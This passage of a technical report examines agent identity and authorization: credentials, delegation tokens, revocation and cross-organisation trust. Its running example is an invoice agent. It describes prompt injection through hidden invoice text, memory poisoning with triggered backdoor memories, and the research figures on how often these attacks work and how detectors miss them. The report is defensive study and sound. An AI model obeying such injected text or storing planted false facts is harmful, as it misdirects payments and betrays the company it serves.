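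The draft also omits retired agents. Sheffer wanted it to describe how an agent's credentials end and how long its name should remain on record for investigators, but the July version still covers only issuing and renewing credentials. If the company replaced the invoice agent and reused its name, an auditor could attribute the old agent's payments to the new one. Carleton's proposal forbids reassigning identifiers, which is a simple fix.

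Other people disputed the basic claim. The IETF notes of the group's July meeting in Vienna record one participant who opposed the draft because it "conflates definition" and another who didn't believe that all agents are workloads. The second asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret would count. The claim is convincing for the invoice agent, which runs as a process the company deployed. It is less convincing for an agent on the clerk's laptop, where the operating system may not distinguish the agent from the clerk. *Comments on draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-00* (Sweeney, 2026) raised a narrower objection to the first version, about gaps in how authority passes along a chain of agents.

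Lombardo is a little generous in describing every component of AIMS as a finished standard, a mature draft or a specification already in use. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed all seven of the group's own documents as drafts, including those for credentials, proof tokens and mutual TLS. The July notes record no progress on the proof token since the meeting in Shenzhen, although its editors hoped to finish by November. A company building the invoice agent now would be safer with SPIFFE certificates, which have been in use for years.

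### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

If the company does all of this well, then when a payment request arrives over mutual TLS, the ledger can verify that whoever is at the other end can use a private key, and that the company's issuer linked this key to the name "invoice agent" within the past hour. These checks don't show why the agent is making the request.

An invoice might contain a line in tiny white type saying that the supplier has changed banks and all payments should go to a new account. The language model reads the line and proposes a payment to that account. The agent program opens a connection with its own key and sends the request. Every check in the previous pages succeeds, because the key has not been stolen and the program is unaltered and running on the right machine.

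A stolen key and a hijacked agent call for different responses. A thief with a copied key sends requests that the agent never made, so the ledger shows payments with no matching entry in the agent's own log. Revoking the credential and issuing a new one stops the thief, provided the company has also fixed the flaw that exposed the key. A hijacked agent makes the payments itself, so the ledger and the log match. Replacing its credential doesn't help, because the new one goes to the same program, which reads the same inbox. Short credential lifetimes and sender-constrained tokens don't help either, because the agent is the rightful sender.

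An attacker who hijacks an agent can also steal its credentials. If the API key is in the text that the model receives, instructions in an invoice can make the agent send the key to an outside address. Sheffer asked for the rule that keeps credentials away from the model for this reason, as he considers the model the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection. The July version of the draft adopted the rule.

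That rule protects the key but doesn't prevent its misuse, since the agent program will still sign whatever payment the model proposes. In his reply to Sheffer, Bu suggests going further by putting the credentials behind a separate component that accepts only narrow requests and can refuse them. For the invoice agent, the model might be allowed to name only a supplier, an invoice number and an amount. The payment component would look up the bank account itself and sign the request. The white text could no longer supply an account number, because the request would have no field for one. It could still lead the model to pay a fake invoice from a real supplier, and the component wouldn't catch a false account number already in the supplier records.

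Many companies would have a person approve each payment. NIST warns that relying on this too heavily leads to consent fatigue. It compares this to attacks in which a criminal who has someone's password sends login prompts to their phone until they tap "approve" to make them stop. An agent that constantly asks for permission gets people into the same habit, even with no attacker involved. A clerk who has approved 300 correct invoices this month probably won't check the next one closely.

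An agent's questions can be risky in another way. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, has a feature called elicitation that requests more information from the user. NIST points out that an agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate that user, and the protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way. To reduce interruptions, some AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance.

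Kasselman and colleagues also require the agent to obtain a grant from the authorization server before it acts. A click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization. With the grant, the ledger would have evidence of approval that a hijacked agent couldn't simply make up, although the grant would be just as valid if the clerk had clicked out of habit.

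## Delegated authority and agents from other organisations

The manager who ordered the packaging has authority to spend the company's money. The invoice agent is given some of that authority and may delegate part of it to the matching agent. Security engineers call this sequence of grants a delegation chain. The ledger, at the end of the chain, receives only the last request, so it needs a token that records who granted what to whom.

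### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two kinds of token for an agent that acts on a user's behalf. An impersonation token names only the user, so the service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from the user. A delegation token names both, with the user in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) criticises the fact that agents often still impersonate their users, which causes the same loss of accountability as sharing a password.

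Jones and colleagues wrote the internet standard for obtaining either kind of token. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the manager, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks them and returns a new token for a particular service. Without an actor token, the agent can only get an impersonation token.

The server must also check whether this agent may act for this manager. The manager's token can include a "may_act" field that names the permitted agent, or the server can apply its own policy. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the requester, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

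### The tokens for one invoice

Suppose the manager signs in at 9:00 and approves a batch of invoices. The invoice agent needs the matching agent to compare one of them with purchase order 7731, which is in the company's order system. The comparison requires three tokens, each valid for 10 minutes.

| Field | Batch token, held by the invoice agent | Matching token, sent to the matching agent | Order token, sent to the order system |
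|---|---|---|---|
| sub (on whose behalf) | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| act (who is acting) | Invoice agent | Invoice agent | Matching agent, and before it the invoice agent |
| aud (where the token works) | Authorization server | Matching agent | Order system |
| scope (permissions) | Read orders, create payments | Read orders | Read order 7731 |

The invoice agent exchanges the batch token for the matching token and sends that with its request. The matching agent then exchanges the matching token for the order token. To pay, the invoice agent exchanges the batch token again, this time for a token that works only at the ledger.

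The order token records the chain by putting one "act" field inside another, with the current actor outermost:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "manager@manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.manufacturer.example",
  "scope": "orders.read:7731",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/matching-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/finance/invoice-agent"
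    }
  }
}
```

The standard lets the order system use very little of this chain. A service must base its decision on the outer fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the company discovers that the invoice agent has been hijacked and adds it to the order system's block list, an order system that follows the standard will still answer the matching agent, even though the hijacked agent started the request. The authorization server has to refuse the exchange to stop the request.

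The agents don't sign their own steps. Only the authorization server signs the token, so the history in the token is no more reliable than that server. *AI Identity* describes the lack of a deployed standard for verifying delegation chains of several hops as the central gap in accountability for agents.

Systems also name the actor in different ways. McGuinness, in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says this forces companies to rely on proprietary conventions, and proposes that "client_id" always mean the registered software, "sub" the person who gave the authority, and "act.sub" whoever is using that authority. These definitions wouldn't settle what to write when three clerks with different permissions share one invoice agent, and South finds that no popular protocol supports agents that serve a group.

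### Transaction Tokens

"Create payments" is a broad permission. A Transaction Token instead describes one piece of work, and every service involved passes it on unchanged. The sample token that Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, provide is for buying 100 Microsoft shares. One for the misdirected payment might contain:

| Field | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
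| txn | 97053963 | A unique number for this transaction |
| sub | Manager | The person on whose behalf it runs |
| req_wl | Invoice agent | The workload that requested the token |
| scope | Pay invoice | The purpose |
| tctx | Invoice 2217, packaging supplier, $40,000, account ending 4471 | Details that must not change |
| rctx | Network address of the original request | The circumstances |
| aud | manufacturer.example | The one trust domain where the token works |
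| exp | 9:05 | The time when it expires |

A token service inside the company signs all of this. If the matching agent raised the amount to $60,000, the signature would no longer be valid. The ledger can compare the requested payment with the signed details, and it can store the transaction number to refuse a second payment under the same token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues consider storing the number a very strong protection against replay, though they say it isn't always feasible when several copies of a service keep separate records. The ledger must still authenticate the sender separately, because a Transaction Token doesn't prove who is presenting it.

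The token protects the details only from the moment the service signs them. The service usually gets them from the workload that requests the token. If hidden text in the invoice has already given the invoice agent a fraudster's account number, the service may sign that number, and every later check will then reject any change to it, even a correction. The draft also lets the token service work out details itself. For payments, the service should look up the account in a source that the agent can't edit.

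The "sub" field is not fully reliable either. For scheduled jobs, the draft allows a workload to name the user in an unsigned statement. If the invoice agent starts its nightly run that way, "manager" in the token means that the agent named the manager and the token service's policy allowed it, and the manager may not have been involved in starting the run.

The Transaction Tokens draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues is close to becoming a standard. It has the working group's consensus, and the group plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. An extension for agents, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), is at an earlier stage. It proposes that the token service issue a replacement token each time one agent hands over to another. The replacement would update the information about the agents but keep the original "sub" and "act", whereas under *OAuth 2.0 Token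 Exchange* "act" changes at every hop. A ledger that received both kinds of token would have to determine which convention applied before it could identify the acting agent.

### Using a supplier's system

A Transaction Token is worthless outside the company, but the invoice agent may need to check an invoice in the packaging supplier's billing system. Campbell and Parecki (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe the general method, in which a signed grant from one organisation obtains an access token from another. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, turn it into a specific procedure for organisations that already share single sign-on. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.)

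The procedure assumes that the company's staff can already log in to the supplier's system with their work accounts. The supplier therefore accepts statements from the company's identity provider, the server that handles staff logins.

1. The manager logs in, and the identity provider gives the invoice agent a signed statement of who the manager is.
2. The agent sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
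3. The identity provider checks whether the company allows this agent to use the supplier's system. If so, it signs a grant that names the manager, the agent's client identifier and the permissions, such as "read invoices".
4. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's authorization server and authenticates itself as that client.
5. The supplier's server finds the manager's account, applies its own rules and issues its own access token, with the same permissions or fewer.
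6. The agent calls the billing system with that token.

The manager never sees a consent screen from the supplier, because the company's administrators made the decision in advance. This reduces consent fatigue, but it also means the supplier relies on the company's identity provider both for logins and for confirmation that the agent has permission to act for the manager.

The sample grants name a person and a client but no actor. An optional "act" field can identify the actor, but the draft leaves the rules for checking it to future work. Parecki and colleagues warn whoever writes those rules that a client could combine a valid user's token with an unrelated actor's token to obtain a grant that overstates the actor's authority. For now, the supplier probably wouldn't learn that a matching agent was involved.

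### Authority may only narrow

Each grant in a delegation chain should pass on the same authority or less. The effective permission is then the intersection of all the grants:

P = G<sub>1</sub> ∩ G<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ G<sub>n</sub>

For spending limits, the intersection is the smallest limit. Suppose the company lets the manager approve payments of up to $100,000 to any supplier, and limits the invoice agent to $50,000. The manager approves a batch of payments of up to $45,000 each to packaging and freight suppliers. The invoice agent then creates a sub-agent for freight and mistakenly grants it $60,000. The sub-agent can still pay freight suppliers only up to $45,000, the smallest of the four limits.

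Tulshibagwale and colleagues require the token service to refuse any request for more than the original token allows, and to refuse if it can't establish what the original allowed. Jones and colleagues don't require an exchanged token to be narrower than the one it replaces, so any such limit depends on how the company configures its server. South describes an alternative in which the holder of a token, in a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, can add restrictions without contacting the issuer and pass the restricted version on. This suits agents that create sub-agents quickly, but it makes the tokens harder to revoke.

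Comparing each grant with its parent can also miss an overspend. If the manager sets a total budget of $45,000 for the batch, and the invoice agent gives three sub-agents $20,000 each, every grant is smaller than the one above it, but together the sub-agents can spend $60,000. The ledger has to keep a running total for the batch, because no single token shows the problem.

#### Misuse within the limits

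The $40,000 payment to the wrong account was below every per-payment limit in this example. Narrowing an agent's authority caps the loss and can rule out some categories of payment, such as those to companies that aren't suppliers. It doesn't stop a payment within the limit when the supplier is genuine but the account number in its record is false.

A sub-agent can also cause a payment that it has no permission to make. For example, the matching agent can only read orders, but if it reports that the goods arrived, the invoice agent may use its own larger authority to pay for them. Permissions shrink down the chain, but a sub-agent's answers can still influence an agent with more authority.

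One response is to tie the permission more closely to the instruction. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an "Intent Mandate" that records the instruction and later a "Cart Mandate" for the specific purchase. For tasks approved in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The protection then depends on how specific those conditions are. The fraud would have met the condition "Pay packaging invoices up to $45,000". "Pay invoice 2217 to the account in the supply contract" would have prevented it, as long as the ledger checked the contract, but a manager who had to write that for every invoice would save little work by delegating the payments.

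### How long access outlives revocation

Suppose the manager withdraws the approval just after 9:00, when the authorization server has already issued the batch token. If the server doesn't recheck the approval at each exchange, a hijacked agent can hold each token until just before it expires and then exchange it for a new one.

| Token | Issued | Expires with a full 10 minutes | Expires if capped by its parent |
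|---|---|---|---|
| Batch token | 9:00 | 9:10 | 9:10 |
| Matching token | Just before 9:10 | Just before 9:20 | 9:10 |
| Order token | Just before 9:20, or just before 9:10 if capped | Just before 9:30 | 9:10 |

Access can therefore continue for up to 30 minutes after revocation in one case and 10 minutes in the other. In general, a chain of n tokens that each last L minutes can extend access to nL minutes, and the cap reduces this to L minutes.

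The authorization server could instead recheck the manager's approval at every exchange. It would issue no more tokens after the revocation, and the last existing one would expire within 10 minutes. Even with both measures, a token could still work for up to 10 minutes after the revocation, because a service that checks only the signature and expiry time can't detect the revocation. To close that gap, the service would have to check each request with the authorization server, which would slow every request and make them all fail when the server is down. That is probably acceptable for payments in the ledger, but the order system can tolerate a 10-minute delay.

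The standards allow a token obtained through an exchange to remain valid after the original is revoked. According to Jones and colleagues, the exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens, and whether revoking one also revokes the other depends on the particular system. A Transaction Token may outlast the token used to obtain it, and the token service may choose whether to check for revocation. Replacement tokens can extend the time further, although Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid replacing an expired token and recommend limiting the number of replacements.

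The delay can be far longer at another organisation. Parecki and colleagues give an example for AI agents in which a grant valid for 300 seconds yields an access token valid for 86,400 seconds, or one day. The numbers are illustrative, and the supplier's server sets its own values. But with those settings, if a manager revoked the agent's access on Monday morning, it could still be reading the supplier's records on Tuesday.

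South suggests sending revocations directly to the services concerned, for example with OpenID Provider Commands, which let an identity provider order another system to end a user's access. South also suggests limiting how many times a token works. This seems especially useful for agents, which can make hundreds of requests in 10 minutes. If a token allows three payments of up to $45,000 each, no more than $135,000 can be spent with it, even if the revocation arrives late.

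### Organisations that share no issuer

Suppose the company receives a message from an agent that claims to work for the packaging supplier. The agent says the supplier has changed banks and future payments should go to a new account. This is the classic business email compromise, with an agent in place of the forged email. The company and the supplier have no common identity provider, so none of the tokens described so far would help.

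An agent can easily get a credential. South points out that the Model Context Protocol relied on a registration method that lets any program sign up with a server and receive credentials, with no link to an accountable person or company. A company dealing with an outside agent therefore needs someone to vouch for that agent, and the available schemes differ in who does so.

| Scheme | Who vouches | For what | Whom the company must trust |
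|---|---|---|---|
| Federation between issuers | The supplier's own issuer | That the agent is the supplier's | That issuer, and any third party that introduced it |
| Decentralized identifiers with verifiable credentials | Whoever signed the credential | Whatever the credential states, such as permission to send invoices | The signer, and the system that publishes its keys |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority | That the agent belongs to a domain name | The authority, the domain name system, and whoever monitors the log |
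| Verifiable organisational identifiers | An issuer approved by GLEIF | The supplier's legal identity | GLEIF, the issuer, and the supplier's control of its own keys |
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator | That the operator's platform sent the request | The operator |

With **federation**, the company configures its systems to accept credentials signed by the supplier's issuer, and the supplier does the same for credentials signed by the company's. The company must accept the supplier's issuer only for the supplier's own names, or the supplier could vouch for agents that claim to belong to its competitors. Separate agreements between every pair of organisations also become unmanageable, because 100 organisations would need 4,950 of them. OpenID Federation, one of the frameworks that South lists, reduces the work by having organisations accept issuers that a common third party vouches for.

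**Decentralized identifiers** do not need a common issuer of names. An organisation or agent creates its own identifier and publishes the matching public key, for example on a website or a blockchain. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such an identifier. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents a framework in which a delegation is a credential with an explicit list of permissions, and claims that organisations can use it to verify each other's agents without prior coordination.

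The company can check the signature on a stranger's credential without any preparation, but it still has to decide whether to trust the signer. A fraudster can create an identifier in seconds and use it to sign a credential that reads "authorised to change the packaging supplier's bank details". The framework has three levels of conformance. The lowest uses existing identifiers and tokens, and the second adds credentials for delegation and support for revocation, so a vendor's claim to conform means little unless the vendor specifies the level.

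**Agent Name Service** builds on domain names, which most companies already have. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the sample name `ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com`. A registration authority links the name to the domain and to the agent's certificate, and a transparency log records the registration. The log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't alter unnoticed, because each new state includes hashes of the earlier entries. If the authority wrongly registered a fraudster's agent under the supplier's domain, the supplier could find the entry.

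Someone has to check the log to discover a false registration, and may do so only after the money has gone. The log also offers no protection against a fraudster who buys a domain that resembles the supplier's and registers it honestly. The specifications are still drafts, and the project does not set permissions: "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

**GLEIF**, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, oversees the 20-character codes that identify companies in financial transactions. It also has a verifiable version of the code, which is a signed credential. GLEIF approves the issuers, an issuer checks the organisation, and the organisation can then sign credentials for people who represent it. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes a GLEIF paper that extends the idea to payments by agents. This is the only one of the five schemes that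 starts from the legal entity, which is what the company has a contract with and would have to sue. But the credential must be tied to the agent's key, or a fraudster could present the supplier's genuine credential with their own key.

**Web Bot Auth**, a narrower proposal at the IETF, would have an agent's platform sign each web request so that a site can recognise the operator whatever network address the request comes from. Many websites block automated visitors, including agents that behave well. South names the security company Cloudflare among the proposal's supporters. The signature doesn't name the user or list any permissions. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's emerging identity layer as a whole has the same limitation, because it tells a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in.

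For the change of bank account, the company would do best to combine the supplier's verifiable legal identity with a delegation credential, signed by the supplier, that specifically covers bank details. It should take the supplier's identifier or domain name from the signed contract rather than from the message, since a fraudster's message will contain an identifier that passes verification. All of these checks will also succeed if someone has hijacked the supplier's real agent, so a phone call to a number already on file would still be worthwhile.

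### Agents that declare nothing

All of these schemes depend on the agent presenting something to check, and many agents won't. A clerk at the company might ask an agent in a web browser to log in to the bank's website and pay a few invoices. The bank's server receives the clerk's cookies from the clerk's laptop, as it does every day, and receives no token with an "act" field. South observes that such agents bypass all the usual controls on programs, because they use the pages meant for people.

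Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, considers this the central uncertainty. Software that tracks how a visitor types and clicks may sometimes detect automation, but it can't reliably establish whether the customer asked for the action. Loosemore advises organisations to treat a valid session as a sign that the visitor controls the account, but not that a person clicked the buttons. He also suggests checking any evidence the agent provides and adding safeguards to the action itself, which are the only protection when the agent provides no evidence: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

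For the bank, they might work like this:

- **Cap.** The bank limits the total that a customer can send to new accounts in one day. This works equally well against a thief, a hijacked agent and a careless clerk, since it doesn't depend on telling them apart.
- **Confirmation.** The bank sends the account holder's name and the amount to the clerk's phone. A pop-up in the browser would be useless, because the agent that made the payment could also click "yes".
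- **Receipt.** The bank notifies the manager as well as the clerk, in case the agent can read and delete the clerk's email.
- **Undo.** Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so the bank holds the first payment to any new account for a day, during which either of them can cancel it.

These limits delay honest customers, and frequent confirmations lead to consent fatigue. Loosemore therefore recommends the limits for actions with serious consequences. He also doubts that methods used for payments will transfer easily to areas such as health care and benefits, where a dollar cap makes little sense.

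If the bank questions every agent that declares itself but lets through those it mistakes for the customer, operators have a good reason not to declare their agents. The bank could avoid this by applying the same limits to everyone and raising them for agents that present a signed grant.

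## How agent memory becomes corrupted

The invoice agent takes the supplier's account number from its memory, so corrupted memory can make it send money to a thief even when the payment request carries a valid credential and a properly narrowed token. Two kinds of attack can corrupt that memory. In storage tampering, an attacker bypasses the agent and changes or deletes stored records, or restores an old copy of the database. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to store harmful content in the normal way, and that content misleads it later.

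### From reading to acting

Memory systems for agents differ in design, but most of them take information through much the same steps.

| Step | What the invoice agent does | How an attacker can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Takes in an email, an invoice or the matching agent's report | Poisoning starts here, with text that the attacker supplies |
| Decide what to save | Picks out facts that look useful for later | A false fact that looks useful gets through |
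| Summarise and merge | Shortens the text and combines it with older notes | The false fact may lose its source or replace a true one |
| Keep | Leaves the notes in cloud A's database between sessions | Storage tampering happens here |
| Retrieve | Searches for notes that bear on a new invoice | A false note does harm only if the search finds it |
| Act | Gives the notes to the model and carries out the step it proposes | The agent pays the wrong account |

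*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent saves content to memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing policy in its system prompt, often one as vague as "save relevant information". It may condense a long conversation when its context window fills up or the session ends. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

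When the agent receives an explicit instruction, that instruction determines what it stores. In the other three cases, the language model selects what to store, and it can't reliably distinguish the owner's input from a stranger's. According to Dash and colleagues, nothing typically checks the selected text before it enters the database.

### One false account number

Suppose an email that appears to come from the packaging supplier arrives on April 7. It asks about a late delivery and mentions that the supplier has changed banks, giving the new account number. It doesn't ask for a payment.

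1. **April 7, morning.** The agent answers the question about the delivery. Its system prompt tells it to keep useful facts about suppliers, and a new account number is plainly useful, so it saves a note.
2. **April 7, evening.** The memory software condenses the day's notes. This one becomes "Packaging supplier: new account ending 4471". The sender's address has gone, and so has any hint that nobody confirmed the change. (Security researchers call this loss of an untrusted origin "laundering".)
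3. **The next five weeks.** The agent pays other suppliers, and its searches don't bring up the note. Someone deletes the original email, which has no effect on the memory.
4. **May 12.** The real supplier sends a real invoice for $40,000. The agent searches its memory for the supplier and finds both the old account and the new one. The model picks the new one because it is more recent.
5. **A minute later.** The agent program signs the request and the ledger pays. The agent then stores a record of a successful payment to the account ending 4471, so the account will look well established next month.

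When the staff investigate, the database log shows that the agent program wrote the note on April 7 with its own credential. If the agent also signs or hashes its notes, those checks succeed too, which proves that nobody has altered the false number since the agent stored it. If an administrator had edited the number directly, the change would have had no matching write by the agent, and the staff might have detected it.

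*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, a September 2026 paper, separates success at writing a false memory, retrieving it and using it. The attack fails if the agent never saves the attacker's claim, if the search doesn't find it, or if the model doesn't use it. The stored note need not repeat the attacker's words, so searching the database for them may find nothing.

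### What access the attacker needs

Early experiments assumed that the attacker had extensive access. *AgentPoison* (2024) attacked three agents by planting records that the agent would retrieve whenever a query contained a trigger phrase. It assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base, so despite its name, the attack is closer to storage tampering than to poisoning.

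*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user's account. It works where users share one agent and one memory, so that one user's conversation can influence another's answers. In the original experiments, the malicious content entered memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

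Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retested MINJA under somewhat more realistic conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. Their agent answered questions about hospital records, and they tried 50 versions of an attack meant to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. When the agent's memory was empty beforehand, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient concerned, success fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

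They infer that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack. That goes further than the experiment, which used one pair of patients and six records. The agent searched its memory by counting the single-character edits between a stored question and a new one, while many current systems compare meanings. The attack also didn't adapt to this search method.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive selective memory systems, which extract and rewrite what they store. The attack plants a backdoor, a false memory that stays dormant until a later query contains a trigger phrase. Each agent started with 2,000 genuine memories, and the attacker, who could only talk to the agent, added one false memory in a single turn of conversation. The table gives the share of triggered queries on which the personal assistant followed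 the false memory.

| Attack | Text stored as it is | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentPoison*, adapted to conversation | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

Selective memory almost defeated the older attacks on LangMem and Mem0, because the software dropped the trigger phrase, reworded it or stored it separately from the false claim. It did little against an attack designed to get around this. Having more genuine records in memory didn't help much either. With 7,000 of them, the search still found the false record more than 95% of the time. These figures cover only queries that contain the trigger, so the attacker also has to get the agent to read the phrase a second time, which isn't very hard if the agent reads invoices from strangers.

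Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes, a popular open-source agent, running it on seven models. The attack succeeded every time with three of them, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 had followed the false memory 88% of the time in the earlier set-up, where separate software saved the memories and Claude only used them to answer. In Hermes, Claude also decided what to save, and it stored the false claim in only 20% of attempts. So a model may reject a suspicious claim in conversation but accept the same claim from memory.

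### Poisoning by email

The sender of the April 7 email needed no account on the company's systems. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests attackers with equally little access, who can only send emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant. In one scenario, the attacker writes that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the attacker a message the user meant for that colleague.

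Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios against five memory systems, each with four language models. The assistants stored the malicious content about 98% of the time, and the stored content changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the most resistant, probably because it treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts. But the assistants' memories covered only one simulated working week, so there were few other notes to compete with a false one.

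Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single poisoned result through many later tasks. They added malicious text once, to something the agent read during its first task, and then let it carry on with up to 34 more. This table shows what happened with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model:

| Memory system | Later tasks where the search found the poison | Of those, tasks where the agent acted on it | All later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
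|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the third. A-MEM and Graphiti both stored the malicious text nearly every time, and the agent acted on it about equally often once the search found it. The difference between 21% and 8% therefore comes almost entirely from retrieval. In one Graphiti run, the database held the malicious text word for word, but the search returned short facts about people and things instead.

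When Yang and colleagues had another model tailor the text to each memory system, the share of runs affected rose to between 30% and 71%. In a harder test, with tasks from several fields and about 50 earlier conversations already in memory, the poison had no effect on later tasks in Letta but still affected 13% to 45% of runs in the other four systems. This supports Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' finding that genuine memories weaken an attack, though the protection is much less complete than their results suggest.

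The corruption also spread when an agent acted on a false note and stored a new memory of what it had done. This happened often, including with the invoice agent on May 12, and Yang and colleagues found such memories in all five systems. Deleting the original note may then achieve nothing, because the later memories remain.

### The price of a better memory

Memory makes the invoice agent more useful. If it remembers that a supplier bills freight separately, it won't query the same charge every month. An agent that saves and looks things up more readily learns more of such details, but it also gives an attacker more opportunities.

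Dash and colleagues compared two agents that differ in this respect, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same language model in both. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and puts its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. The researchers built 3,240 test cases in six classes. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the agent stored the malicious content, and the second is how often that content, once stored, influenced a later session.

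| Class of attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | 18%, then 44% | 43%, then 86% |
| A command that takes effect after an ordinary reply from the user | 68%, then 14% | 76%, then 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45%, then 11% | 85%, then 70% |
| A plausible false fact | 8%, then 6% | 65%, then 42% |
| A false record of a past success | 32%, then 12% | 73%, then 35% |
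| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | 58%, then 62% |

Multiplying the two figures for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The false account number belongs in the "plausible false fact" row, which has the widest gap in storage between the two agents.

The two agents differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much each setting contributes. Dash and colleagues also didn't measure how much more useful the freer memory was. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested one setting by itself, the number of memories the agent retrieves for each question. Raising it from three to ten increased MINJA's success rate from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% on Llama.

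Some evidence suggests that defenses against memory poisoning can also make agents less useful. Wang and colleagues tried a filter that discards oddly worded text before the agent can store it. Moving from the loosest to the strictest setting cut their attack's success rate from 88% to 40%, but it also cut the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 86% to 71%. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a model score how far to trust each candidate memory. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious.

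### What prompt-injection detectors miss

Many companies already scan incoming text for prompt injection. These scans mainly look for text that gives the agent orders, but poisoned text often contains none. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42% of those that read like ordinary information. Torres and colleagues found a bigger gap with their own version of PromptArmor, which caught 85% of the emails written as commands and 6% of the politely worded ones. Another detector, DataFilter, caught no emails of either kind.

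Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks helped little. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose from 38% to 48%, with more false alarms, while PromptArmor's fell from 68% to 62%. This isn't surprising, because "We have changed banks" is a normal thing for a supplier to write, and a detector that checks only the wording can't tell whether it is true. Even a clerk would have to phone the supplier to find out.

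Timing is another weakness, because the detector examines the email in April, but in May the agent takes the account number from its own memory, which the company may not scan. An agent that withstands ordinary prompt injection isn't necessarily safe. Torres and colleagues tested five systems, and standard injection attacks almost always failed against three of them. All three still stored the poisoned emails and acted on them.

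#### Notes that are harmless alone

A company could instead compare each new note with what the memory already holds. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026; separate from the paper by Wang and colleagues) tested this kind of consistency check, using 1,227 cases on ten models. Without a defence, the poison changed the agent's answer 63% of the time.

| Form of the poison | No defence | Consistency check |
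|---|---|---|
| One false record | 45% | 5% |
| A false claim split over several records | 52% | 23% |
| A record that matters only in a certain situation | 77% | 28% |

The check works well on a single false record and would have a fair chance of catching an account number that contradicts the one on file. It does worse when a false claim is split across several records, because it judges each record when the agent writes it, and each part is plausible by itself. The parts do harm only when a later search returns them together. Poisoned content that came from tools or other agents also did more damage than poisoned content typed by a user, which matters for a company whose invoice agent accepts whatever the matching agent reports.

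Gao and colleagues also offer a way to find the notes behind a bad decision: take a note out, run the decision again and see what changes. Let Δ<sub>1</sub> be the effect of removing one note, Δ<sub>2</sub> the effect of removing another, and Δ<sub>12</sub> the effect of removing both. The interaction between them is

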